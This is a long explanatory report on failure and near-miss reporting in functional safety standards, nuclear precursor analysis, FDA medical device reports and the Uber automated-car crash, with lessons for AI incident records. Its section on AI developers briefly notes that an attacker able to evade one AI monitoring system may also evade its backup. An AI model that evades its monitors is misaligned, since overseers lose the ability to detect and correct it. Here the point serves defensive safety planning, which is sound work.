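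Defenders answer that some limit is better than trusting the calculation alone. exida's *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints* argues that the tables stop anyone from claiming that a single set of equipment has reduced a risk ten-million-fold. The company has a commercial interest in the system because it certifies products against the standard, but the point is sound. Lundteigen and Rausand themselves come close to it in their lecture slides, *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, where they call the constraints useful for preserving good practice but also ask whether they might be a "false comfort". The argument is a good defence of requiring a backup but a weaker defence of the SFF, since a committee could require backups without letting a maker's own classification decide how many.

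The 2010 edition offers such an alternative, Route 2H. It does not use the SFF and requires a backup at SIL 3 regardless of how the maker has labelled the failures, so relabelling would not help the valve assembly. The maker must also base its failure rates on field experience and allow for their uncertainty. Lundteigen reports that exida suggests this should mean 30 million hours of use in at least ten applications. A thousand devices would need 3.4 years to accumulate that much, assuming their owners recorded every failure properly, and a software update could make the data invalid.

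The SFF seems likely to remain in the next edition of the standard. The draft third edition of Part 2, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote in February 2025, keeps the SFF calculation and the tables of permitted levels, but adds requirements for self-tests. The 2010 edition remains in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new one.

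### Running with a known fault

Detecting a dangerous failure makes a plant safer only if someone then repairs the fault or shuts the plant down. Lundteigen notes that analysts may count a detected dangerous failure toward the safe failure fraction (SFF) only if staff can resolve it quickly compared with the time available to respond to a hazard, or if it forces the equipment into its safe state. Summers found that in nearly every analysis she reviewed, the analysts assumed that an operator would hear the alarm and step in at once. But many plants install automatic protection because an operator cannot respond fast enough.

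Repair time also affects the probability of failure. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) multiplies the rate of dangerous failures by the average time the equipment is out of action. The valve assembly has 300 detected failures per billion hours. If technicians repair each within eight hours, these failures add only 0.02 to the earlier result of 4.4 in 10,000. If repairs take 30 days and the plant keeps running, they add about 2.2, which raises the result by half. The SFF is 80% in either case.

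For this reason assessors look for a time limit. Lundteigen's sample checklist for an independent review includes whether the system shuts down automatically if nobody has fixed a fault within the required time. If a fault on a critical input only sets off an alarm, the assessor checks that the operators' procedures state clearly what to do. Technicians sometimes bypass a safety function, for instance to test a sensor without stopping the plant. IEC 61511 requires operators to authorise bypasses, log them and provide other protection while a bypass is in place. The log matters because a forgotten bypass leaves the tank unprotected while everything appears to work normally.

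ISO 26262 has a separate metric for faults that cause no harm until a second fault occurs. Car computers, for example, use a checking circuit to correct errors in memory. If the circuit breaks, the car drives as before, but the next memory error goes uncorrected. The standard calls the broken circuit a latent fault if neither the car's self-tests nor the driver detects it within a set time. For the most safety-critical functions, at least 90% of the faults that could not cause harm alone should either be harmless in combination too or be detected in time. The metric therefore covers a broken self-test that an engineer might dismiss as "no effect" under IEC 61508. ISO 26262 lacks a "no effect" class, but Analog Devices suspects that engineers can still improve its metrics by counting irrelevant failures as safe.

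Even an honest design estimate can be wrong, so IEC 61511 requires plants to compare equipment's actual performance with the design assumptions. (The 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, is still the one IEC (2026) sells as current.) Summers cites a sample of pressure sensors from several makers whose theoretical time between dangerous failures was three to ten times longer than plant owners had experienced. If the valve assembly had 300 undetected failures per billion hours instead of 100, its probability of failure with yearly tests would be about 13 in 10,000, which is too high for SIL 3.

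Lundteigen describes how a plant should find this out. Staff record each failure in the maintenance system, and a specialist classifies it and periodically recalculates the failure rate and the probability. If the result is too high, the plant must test more often. Testing the assembly every six months would bring the probability back to 6.6 in 10,000. She warns that more frequent testing compensates for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable, so the plant should also consider replacing it. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF sets out methods for updating the rates and test intervals in its *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023).

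The adjustment also works in the other direction, so a plant with good results may test less often to save money. Safety therefore depends partly on accurate records. If technicians free a sticking valve every spring but stop recording it, the calculated failure rate falls, and the plant may lengthen the time between tests, so a stuck valve can go unnoticed for longer.

The tests can also miss faults. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* gives a version of the formula for this case, in which the missed faults accumulate over the equipment's whole life. If the yearly test of the original assembly finds 90% of hidden failures and the assembly stays in service for 15 years, its average probability of failure is 10.5 in 10,000 instead of 4.4, and more than half of that comes from the 10% of failures the test misses.

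### Errors that are not faults

All these methods assume that engineers can tell when a device has failed. *Safe vs Dangerous* describes a case where this is uncertain. A toxic gas meter has a stated accuracy of plus or minus 2%, and a stuck digit in its electronics makes it read 1% too low. An engineer could call the fault dangerous, because the alarm is now slightly less likely to sound, or "no effect", because the reading is still within specification.

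A learned system, which engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand, can go wrong even when every part is working. For example, the specification for a car's camera system might allow it to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. When it misses one, its chips and software may have run exactly as designed. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so in that case there would be none to record.

The calculations used for hidden failures do not fit such errors either. A valve works until it sticks, and a later test will find the fault. The camera system's weakness has been there since training and appears only in certain scenes, so the system can pass the same test every year. A second copy of the system would be a poor backup because it would miss the same pedestrian. This resembles what IEC 61508 calls a systematic failure, one built in by design rather than caused by wear. The 2025 draft of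 Part 2 states that engineers generally cannot calculate the probability of systematic failures. It allows a maker to treat the target failure rate as achieved if the maker has met all the standard's requirements, many of which concern how people specify, design and check the system.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills part of the gap for cars. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system's specification or performance that can cause danger without a fault. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, explains that ISO 21448 applies alongside ISO 26262 to systems with complex sensors such as cameras and radar. Engineers search for conditions that trigger an insufficiency, for instance low sun behind a pedestrian, and must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A missed pedestrian is therefore a safety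 problem to investigate, even if the system has met its target on average.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles and works together with the other two. It was published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step short of a full ISO standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses it to derive requirements for a module that detects whether an automated car is inside the area it was designed for. The recommended starting points include insufficiencies discovered once a system is in use. An error on the road can therefore lead to a new requirement if someone has recorded it as an error and not merely as part of the permitted one in 1,000. Developers of automated vehicles use running measures called safety performance indicators to help with this.

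Standards for industrial equipment are further behind. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. A trained model's specification exists only implicitly, in its training data, and nobody can review its code line by line. IEC's draft of the third edition adds a clarification about AI to the scope of Part 1. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. ISO and IEC are now turning the report into a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on Part 1 of that specification, lists the same three uses. Part 3, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC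 closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

Guarding the AI with conventional equipment avoids having to prove that the AI is reliable. If a learned controller lets the pressure in the tank climb too high, an ordinary valve closes. In the safety calculation, the controller's error counts as a demand on the valve, not as a failure of the safety function. But the accident rate still depends on how often those demands occur. If the valve's probability of failure on demand is 4.4 in 10,000, one demand every ten years leads to an accident about once in 23,000 years, and one demand a year leads to an accident about once in 2,300 years. The valve's SFF, SIL and probability of failure would be the same in both cases, so the plant would have to count the times the valve closed correctly to notice that the controller had become ten times worse.

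## Nuclear precursor reports: counting degraded states that harmed no one

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which counts failures at nuclear power stations even when they hurt nobody. Its analysts review reports of safety equipment that broke down or that staff had switched off. For each event, they calculate the probability of core damage, in which the fuel overheats so badly that it begins to break up or melt. The NRC calls an event a precursor if it would form part of the path to such an accident and this probability is high enough.

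### A stuck valve, twice

On 24 September 1977 a false signal cut off the water to one of the steam generators at Davis-Besse, a six-month-old reactor in Ohio. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so losing the water raised the pressure in the cooling system and a relief valve opened. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes how the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Coolant escaped, and within six minutes the remaining water had reached its boiling point. The operators' gauge misleadingly showed a high water level. The operators took about 25 minutes to realise that the valve was open and to shut off the pipe with a second valve.

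When a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, the reactor was at only 9% power, and the fuel survived. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor near full power. The operators did not shut off the leak for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. Derivan, who wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, which began almost exactly as the later accident did.

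The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that such valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The company had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers had warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The Commission concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident.

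A review committee had already advised NRC in 1978 to analyse precursors as they appeared, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). An inquiry after the accident called for a systematic study of operating experience across the industry. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, dates the programme to 1979. The programme also covers earlier events, including the 1977 valve failure, which analysts estimated had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

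### From an event report to a probability

Plant operators must send the NRC a licensee event report after certain events, such as an unplanned shutdown or the loss of a safety function. Idaho National Laboratory screens out about 85% of these reports for the NRC. Inspection findings are a second source. In October 2024 an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power if the grid fails, broke down during a 24-hour test at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The operator issued no event report, but the failure was still counted because of an inspection finding.

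For a detailed analysis, the analyst uses a computer model of the plant. The model contains the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to core damage, with a probability for each failure or error. The analyst marks the broken equipment as failed, leaves the other probabilities unchanged and runs the model again.

If the event could itself have started an accident, the result is the probability that core damage would have followed. In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to the cables of several safety systems while using a candle to look for air leaks. Operators managed to cool both reactors, but NRC puts the probability of core damage at 4 in 10.

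If equipment was out of action but nothing else happened, NRC calculates the probability that the outage added:

added probability of core damage = increase in core damage frequency × exposure

Exposure here is how long the equipment could not do its job. Suppose losing a pump raises the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10,000 a year, and the pump is out for 30 days. The outage adds 0.0001 × 30/365 = 0.0000082, or about 8 in a million, to the probability of core damage. The NRC's threshold for a degraded condition is one in a million, so the outage is a precursor.

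NRC also uses names for the more serious precursors, and a set of colours for inspection findings:

| Added probability of core damage | Precursor programme | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
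| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. By 2005 NRC had a target of zero a year.

### Outages that the licence permits

A plant's licence sets how long it may run with a piece of equipment out of service. An analyst may reject an event if the outage was shorter than this limit, so the programme does exempt some accepted failures. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes an event at Hatch, a plant in Georgia, where electronic noise shut off an emergency cooling system for about four hours in December 2023. The licence allowed 14 days, and the analyst dismissed the event without calculating its risk.

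That seems sensible for a four-hour outage, but if the pump in the example were out for ten days, it would add 2.7 in a million, well over the threshold. An analyst could still leave it out under a 14-day limit.

The exemption is narrower than it looks because NRC's precursor programme counts an outage from when the equipment stopped being able to work. Under the licence, an outage normally begins when staff discover the fault, which may be months later. At Catawba in South Carolina, a broken controller on a ventilation fan for a generator room led to a precursor in 2024 with an exposure of 274 days.

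Analysts also look for overlapping outages, including permitted ones. In one of NRC's examples, a generator fails its monthly test and is found to have been broken since the previous test. During that month, staff had taken the plant's other generator out of service for five days of planned maintenance. If losing one generator raises the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10,000 a year, and losing both raises it by 1 in 500, the 25 days with one generator missing add about 7 in a million to the probability of core damage. The five days with both missing add about 27 in a million, although a maintenance log would show them as routine work.

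In the model, each generator is already under maintenance 1.48% of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. If the actual overlap was shorter than expected, analysts can rely on that figure. They calculate a longer overlap separately to avoid counting the same maintenance twice.

An event can be a precursor without anyone being at fault. NRC's inspection ratings apply to poor performance by the operator and generally cover one deficiency at a time. After a generator failed at Sequoyah in Tennessee, NRC decided that no such deficiency had caused the failure. The precursor analysts still calculated an added risk of 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other, and counted both as precursors.

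The rule for unplanned shutdowns is more lenient. An event counts only if its risk exceeds that of permanently losing the main systems that carry away heat at the same plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. Hunter gives a 6 in a million probability of core damage, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. The rule keeps ordinary shutdowns out of the count, but it also sets a higher threshold for plants less able to withstand the loss of those systems.

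### Ten precursors in 2024

Operators issued 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of the events and found nine precursors, and the failure of the Waterford generator was a tenth. Nine of the ten were in the lowest band, and the NRC had not settled the rating of the generator failure when Hunter's report was published in April 2025.

NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. Preventing one bad storm from cutting off a plant's power could therefore reduce risk more than preventing dozens of minor precursors. NRC publishes a yearly index of total risk as well as the number of events.

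The separate counts for each type of equipment are also useful. Generator failures caused 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equalling the record from 1990–1992, when more reactors were running. Hunter reports the increase but finds no statistically significant trend over the decade. With so few events a year, such a test can easily miss a real deterioration, so the raw count justifies examining generators despite the test result. Anyone can look up the individual events in the database on NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page.

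### The corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had a second, more serious failure in 2002. The cooling water in such reactors contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Acid had leaked and built up on the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid over the core.

People at the plant and at NRC had known about the deposits. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) records that NRC staff believed dry boric acid was not corrosive and did not regard the build-up as a safety issue. Some staff knew about leaking flanges, but nobody pursued the leaks. The industry had argued in letters in 1993 and 1995 that an existing programme would find leaks before they caused a real problem. During the 2000 refuelling shutdown, NRC's resident inspector saw the view of rust and acid on the head that GAO, Congress's auditing office, later published.

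In early 2002 the plant shut down to refuel and to inspect the nozzles through which the control-rod drives enter the vessel. Its owner, FirstEnergy, had agreed to bring the shutdown forward by six weeks, to 16 February. NIRS (2002), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, accused NRC of ignoring its own safety principles by letting the reactor run that long. Inspectors found cracks through three nozzles. On 6 March, as workers removed a machine from one of them, the nozzle tipped over, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Sound steel would have held it upright, but acid had eaten through the carbon steel and left only a thin stainless steel lining to contain the full pressure of the coolant, according to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest*.

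NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. This estimate covered the cracked nozzles and corroded head together with two other weaknesses. Debris might have clogged the sump from which emergency pumps would draw water, and the pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating it. Rating each problem alone would have missed the danger of having all of them at once. In NRC's 2024 list, the event was still the most recent significant precursor.

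But the programme produced this rating only after workers had found the hole. Staff who thought dry acid was harmless had little reason to report it as a failure, much as Shuttle engineers came to treat lost foam as a repair job. FirstEnergy's own investigators blamed inadequate inspection of the head for letting the corrosion continue (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*). A precursor programme needs adequate inspections because its model includes only the faults that people enter into it.

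### Weaknesses of the calculation

The 6 in 1,000 figure also leaves out why the corrosion went on for so long. According to *LessonsLearned REACTOR VESSEL HEAD DEGRADATION*, a summary of the official inquiry, the owner had failed to ensure that safety issues received proper attention, and NRC had failed to put together information it already had. Plant models do not include such habits, although these could let several systems deteriorate at once. NRC keeps some record of organisational causes. Hunter reports that inspection findings with a significant effect on risk most often involved inadequate procedures or ineffective programmes for fixing known problems. Inspectors can use that tally to identify a weak maintenance department, but they cannot use it to measure how much the department has increased the chance of an accident.

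The models have other gaps. The 1977 valve event began in a type of control system that the main reactor risk study of the time had not considered. NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to all its plant models until December 2017. Most of the models still lack internal fires, internal floods or both, so analysts have to judge those risks from other studies.

Changes in method make the long-term trend harder to interpret. NRC thinks the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some risks. Its early screening also usually excluded safety equipment failures if a backup still worked, so it probably undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s. Precursors have fallen sharply since then, but NRC advises against judging the industry's safety from these figures alone.

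Slow analysis has been another problem. NRC took almost three years to publish its final figure for the corroded head. It analysed the events of 1982 and 1983 some 13 to 14 years later, when plant staff remembered few of the details and had often changed the equipment. Analysts now work faster, so they may finish before a report of an overlapping failure arrives, and they do not redo completed analyses. They check for the overlap when the later report arrives, but only if the later event itself passes the initial screening.

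### What AI developers would need

To make the same calculation, AI developers would first have to agree on an outcome comparable to core damage, such as the theft of a dangerous model. They would then need to map the safeguards against it and estimate the probability that each one fails. The NRC can draw on decades of records from pumps and generators that change little from year to year, but AI companies replace their models and safeguards much more often. An attacker who learns how to evade one monitoring system may also be able to evade its backup, so multiplying their separate failure rates could make the combination look far safer than it is.

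Companies would also have to report disabled or weakened safeguards to someone outside the company, which goes further than most current definitions of an AI incident. An independent body would have to analyse the reports. When the NRC reorganised its programme in 1998, its commissioners insisted that the analysts remain independent of the staff who license reactors.

AI developers can start keeping records before they have reliable probabilities. The NRC began with rough calculations. A company could log every period in which a safeguard was off or not working properly, counting from when the fault began and including planned maintenance. The log would show, for example, that a monitoring system and its backup were down on the same five days, though it would not produce a figure such as 8 in a million.

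## Medical device summaries: known failures exempted from public reports

The NRC publishes the precursors it counts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires reports of medical device failures that hurt nobody. But for about 20 years it let some manufacturers report well-known failures to a separate file that doctors and patients could not see.

### The duty to report

Manufacturers must tell FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report, within 30 days, any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Suppose a surgical stapler, which cuts tissue and seals the edges, jams during an operation and the surgeon closes the wound by hand. The patient is unharmed, but the company must still report the jam if another one would be likely to kill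 or seriously injure someone. This duty covers many near misses, whereas a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act must already have led to harm or another listed consequence.

FDA receives over two million reports a year, most of them about malfunctions, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Since 1999 the public has been able to search them in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, or MAUDE. Doctors use MAUDE to look up faults they have encountered, and hospital engineers check it before buying equipment. FDA planned to make the data available in a new system, AEMS, in 2026.

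FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the page where anyone can download MAUDE reports, warns against using them to calculate how often a device fails. Many failures go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused each event, and the reports do not include how often people use the device.

### How the exemption worked

FDA began its Alternative Summary Reporting programme in 1997. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, described its origins in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a March 2019 investigation by Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News). About 15 staff had to review thousands of reports each month, and many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He proposed that manufacturers send spreadsheets of familiar problems instead, so that reviewers could quickly spot new problems or a sudden rise in old ones.

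A manufacturer had to apply for an exemption for a particular device and type of event. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000), the guidance for applicants, required a quarterly list with one line per event. Each line contained the manufacturer's complaint number, the model, the date the company learned of the event, and codes for what had happened to the device and the patient, but not the written account that accompanies an ordinary report. The exemption covered serious injuries but excluded fires, explosions, anything the manufacturer considered unusual, and deaths, except some involving heart valves.

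The guidance also introduced code 93, "Device problem already known - no evaluation will be performed". Manufacturers still had a general duty to investigate complaints, but this code let them record a failure as already known without examining the device. If a stapler already known to jam began jamming for a new reason, such as a supplier changing a spring, a manufacturer that assumed it was the old problem could give the new jams the same code.

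### Eighty-four reports, or nearly 10,000

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. Yet when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

Kaiser Health News found that MAUDE held so little because FDA was accepting stapler malfunction reports through a non-public summary programme. In 2016 manufacturers filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while FDA accepted nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the programme. At least 1.1 million reports on all devices had gone into the non-public file since 2016. FDA published the list of exempted devices when the programme was small but later stopped. Robert Califf, who was FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017,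 told the reporters he had never heard of the programme.

The day after the investigation appeared, FDA wrote to doctors about staplers. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency had counted more than 41,000 individual reports on staplers and staples from January 2011 to March 2018, including 366 deaths. FDA said in the letter that "many more" malfunctions had been reported in summaries, which it was still analysing.

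The full count appeared in May 2019, in papers for a panel of FDA's advisers. *4 ways to prevent harm from surgical staplers*, by ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, gives the total as 109,997 reports since 2011: 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions. KFF Health News reported from the same papers, in *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, that over 56,000 of these reports had never been public.

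That leaves about 54,000 public reports over eight years, which seems inconsistent with 84 in 2016. The larger figure includes reports on staples, which FDA lists as a separate product, although experts told the reporters that the two names described the same problem. A surgeon who searched only for staplers would therefore have missed both the exempted reports and the public ones filed under staples.

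MedTech Dive reported that FDA's review of published studies found a median stapler malfunction rate of 1.8%, and that in some surveys up to 73% of surgeons had experienced a misfire or malfunction. The two figures are compatible. If each operation has a 1.8% chance of a malfunction, a surgeon who has done 100 stapled operations has about an 84% chance of having seen at least one.

FDA ended the programme in June 2019, revoking the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions, and released the reports it had received since 1999. Kaiser Health News counted 5.7 million reports of injuries and malfunctions. FDA says the files contain over six million records, some of which supplement earlier reports. It says it had not published the files before because their format was incompatible with MAUDE.

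### Why "well known" was not enough

FDA justified the exemption by pointing to reviewers' limited time. Jeff Shuren, then head of its device centre, argued that summaries let staff concentrate on new and poorly understood risks. He also noted in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the devices' labels often already described the exempted events. The argument about time has force, since two million reports a year is about 5,500 a day. Reading repeated reports of a familiar jam may leave a reviewer less time for the first report of a battery fire.

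But a well-known problem can still get worse. S. Lori Brown, a former FDA official, found that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 stapler reports in the programme's first 28 months, or about 2,200 a year. By 2016 they were filing nearly 10,000 a year, more than four times as many. Surgeons may have been using more staplers, or manufacturers may have been reporting more diligently. Without knowing the number of operations, nobody could tell from the reports whether the staplers had become less reliable.

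FDA could see that the number had risen, and watching for such rises was part of Kessler's plan. But the exemption removed known failures from the count available to outsiders, who were also looking for patterns. Homa Alemzadeh, a computer engineer, was using MAUDE data to develop software that would detect errors during robotic surgery. She did not know that FDA had let the makers of one surgical robot file a single report covering about 1,400 alleged injuries.

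That robot report came under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs, also used this exemption, and one of their reports covered 1,175 patients. Anyone counting reports would have counted it as one injury. A third exemption, for deaths and injuries recorded in medical registries, let a heart valve maker report as many as 297 deaths in one filing. Whether repeated AI failures count as one incident or many remains unsettled. These exemptions offer a practical answer, which is that one report can cover many failures without hiding them if the number of failures is as easy to find as the report.

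Starting or stopping an exemption also makes the public figures hard to compare across years. Medtronic, a leading stapler maker, stopped using summary reports in July 2017. Its public reports on staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. The company told MedTech Dive that the growth in public stapler reports from 2016 to 2018 came from the change in reporting and had nothing to do with quality. That is plausible, but a real decline in quality during those years would have been hard to distinguish from the effect of the reporting change.

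The secrecy may also have delayed regulation. Until 2021, FDA kept internal staplers in class I, its lowest-risk category, which also includes tongue depressors, so manufacturers could sell them without its review. Jack Mitchell of the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit, was surprised that FDA had not reclassified them sooner, since it alone had the 56,000 unpublished reports. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), the order that moved them to class II, notes that the agency may rely only on publicly available evidence for such a decision. This rule may have made the unpublished reports hard to use.

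Some commenters on the order objected that FDA should weigh the reports against the large number of operations in which staplers work. They were right that the reports should be compared with a count of operations, and a registry of stapled operations could have provided one. Some of FDA's advisers thought a registry would be useful, but the panel was divided and FDA chose not to require it.

### The public successor

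FDA had already set up a replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting programme, in August 2018. It covers more than 5,600 types of device, including cardiac stents and mechanical heart valves. Manufacturers of eligible devices can use it without applying, but not for deaths, serious injuries or new kinds of malfunction. Hogan Lovells' *MDR single report exemption and ASRs* (2019) explains that manufacturers combine malfunctions with the same brand, model and problem code into one report.

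| | Individual report | Alternative Summary Reporting (1997–2019) | Voluntary summary reporting (since 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Known malfunctions and serious injuries | Known malfunctions |
| Usual timing | Within 30 days | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Format | One report per event | One line per event | One report per group, with the number of events |
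| What the public could see | The report, in MAUDE | Nothing at first, quarterly totals from 2017, the full files from 2019 | The group report, in MAUDE |

The new programme is more open but in one respect less detailed. The old spreadsheets listed and dated every event separately, whereas a group report combines them. If a manufacturer has 40 identical jams in one quarter and 400 in the next, it files one report each time, and only someone who checks the number of events will notice the tenfold increase. FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* calls transparency to the public a key principle of the scheme, whichever format a manufacturer uses.

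FDA's *Product Classification* lists staplers as ineligible, so their malfunctions must be reported individually unless another exemption applies. FDA's public *TPLC* page on staplers lists reports and events separately. In 2023, 109 reports covered 181 events, so counting only reports would have missed two-fifths of the events. More than half of the reports since 2021 record no patient symptoms, which suggests that requiring malfunction reports does bring near misses into the public count.

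The same page shows that reports jumped to 1,126 in 2024, with 1,082 in 2025. Staplers may have failed more often, or a manufacturer may have changed how it files reports, which FDA warns can alter the numbers even when devices perform as before. Anyone can now see the jump, but finding its cause would still require knowing the number of operations and how manufacturers file reports.

### Devices that contain AI

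MAUDE's fields suit physical products better than software that learns from data. They include a lot number, an expiry date, the date of manufacture and whether the hospital returned the device. There is no dedicated field for the software version or for whether the device uses AI, so researchers have to find reports on AI devices through brand names, product codes or approval numbers.

A program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might miss more strokes after an update, but reports from before and after the update may list the same brand and model number. A researcher can then separate them only if the person reporting happened to mention the version in the written account.

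A gradual loss of accuracy is harder still to report because it doesn't happen on a particular date. Suppose a hospital installs new scanners, and over the following year the share of strokes the program misses rises from 5% to 8%. Each miss looks like the misses the hospital already tolerated. A radiologist who catches the stroke anyway may see no malfunction to report, since the manufacturer never promised that the program would find every stroke. Even if the radiologist reports every miss, MAUDE will not contain the number of scans, so its users cannot calculate the increase in the miss rate.

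Shuren called active surveillance, in which FDA would continuously analyse data from routine care, "the future" of detecting problems with devices. FDA had been developing a system for this since 2012, and Congress provided money in 2019 to start building the surveillance part. For the stroke program, a hospital could compare every scan result with the patient's final diagnosis and record the software version each time. The hospital could then count both the misses and the total number of scans, without relying on a busy radiologist to decide that a familiar error was worth reporting.

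## Automated driving: good averages and repeated errors

Automated cars log the distance they drive, so their developers know how much the cars are used, which was missing from the stapler reports. By the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test cars had driven one loop of streets in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. That evening, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

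### A delay to avoid false alarms

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before Uber's car hit Herzberg. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its human operators to expect them.

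With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to then hold off braking for one second. Uber told investigators it was concerned about false alarms, in which a car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than Uber's limits allowed. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

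The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was traveling at 39 mph. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, the built-in system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one five months before the crash.

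The car reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. The delay was within specification, so the danger falls under ISO 21448, not ISO 26262. Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in needless hard braking, though by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

### What Uber knew from earlier crashes

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* summarises Uber's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, from September 2016 to March 2018, in which a test car was in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Test cars hit something only twice. One struck a bent post in a cycle lane, and another hit a parked car after the operator swerved away from oncoming traffic.

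A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, so Uber would have needed to examine each of the 25 crashes before attributing it to a careless driver. No test car had hit a pedestrian, so the list of crashes gave no warning that the software had trouble with people crossing mid-block, though a list of near misses might have.

One of Uber's own managers thought the company was neglecting such warnings. BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* reports that Robbie Miller, who managed operations for Uber's self-driving lorries, emailed executives five days before Herzberg died. He wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February". That would be about 14 in one month, while the records given to the NTSB showed 37 in a year and a half, perhaps because they included only cars in autonomous mode. Miller described a car that drove several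 metres along a pavement, and a collision avoided only because another vehicle swerved. He complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or even weeks. He wanted Uber to stop testing after every accident and to review even minor incidents immediately.

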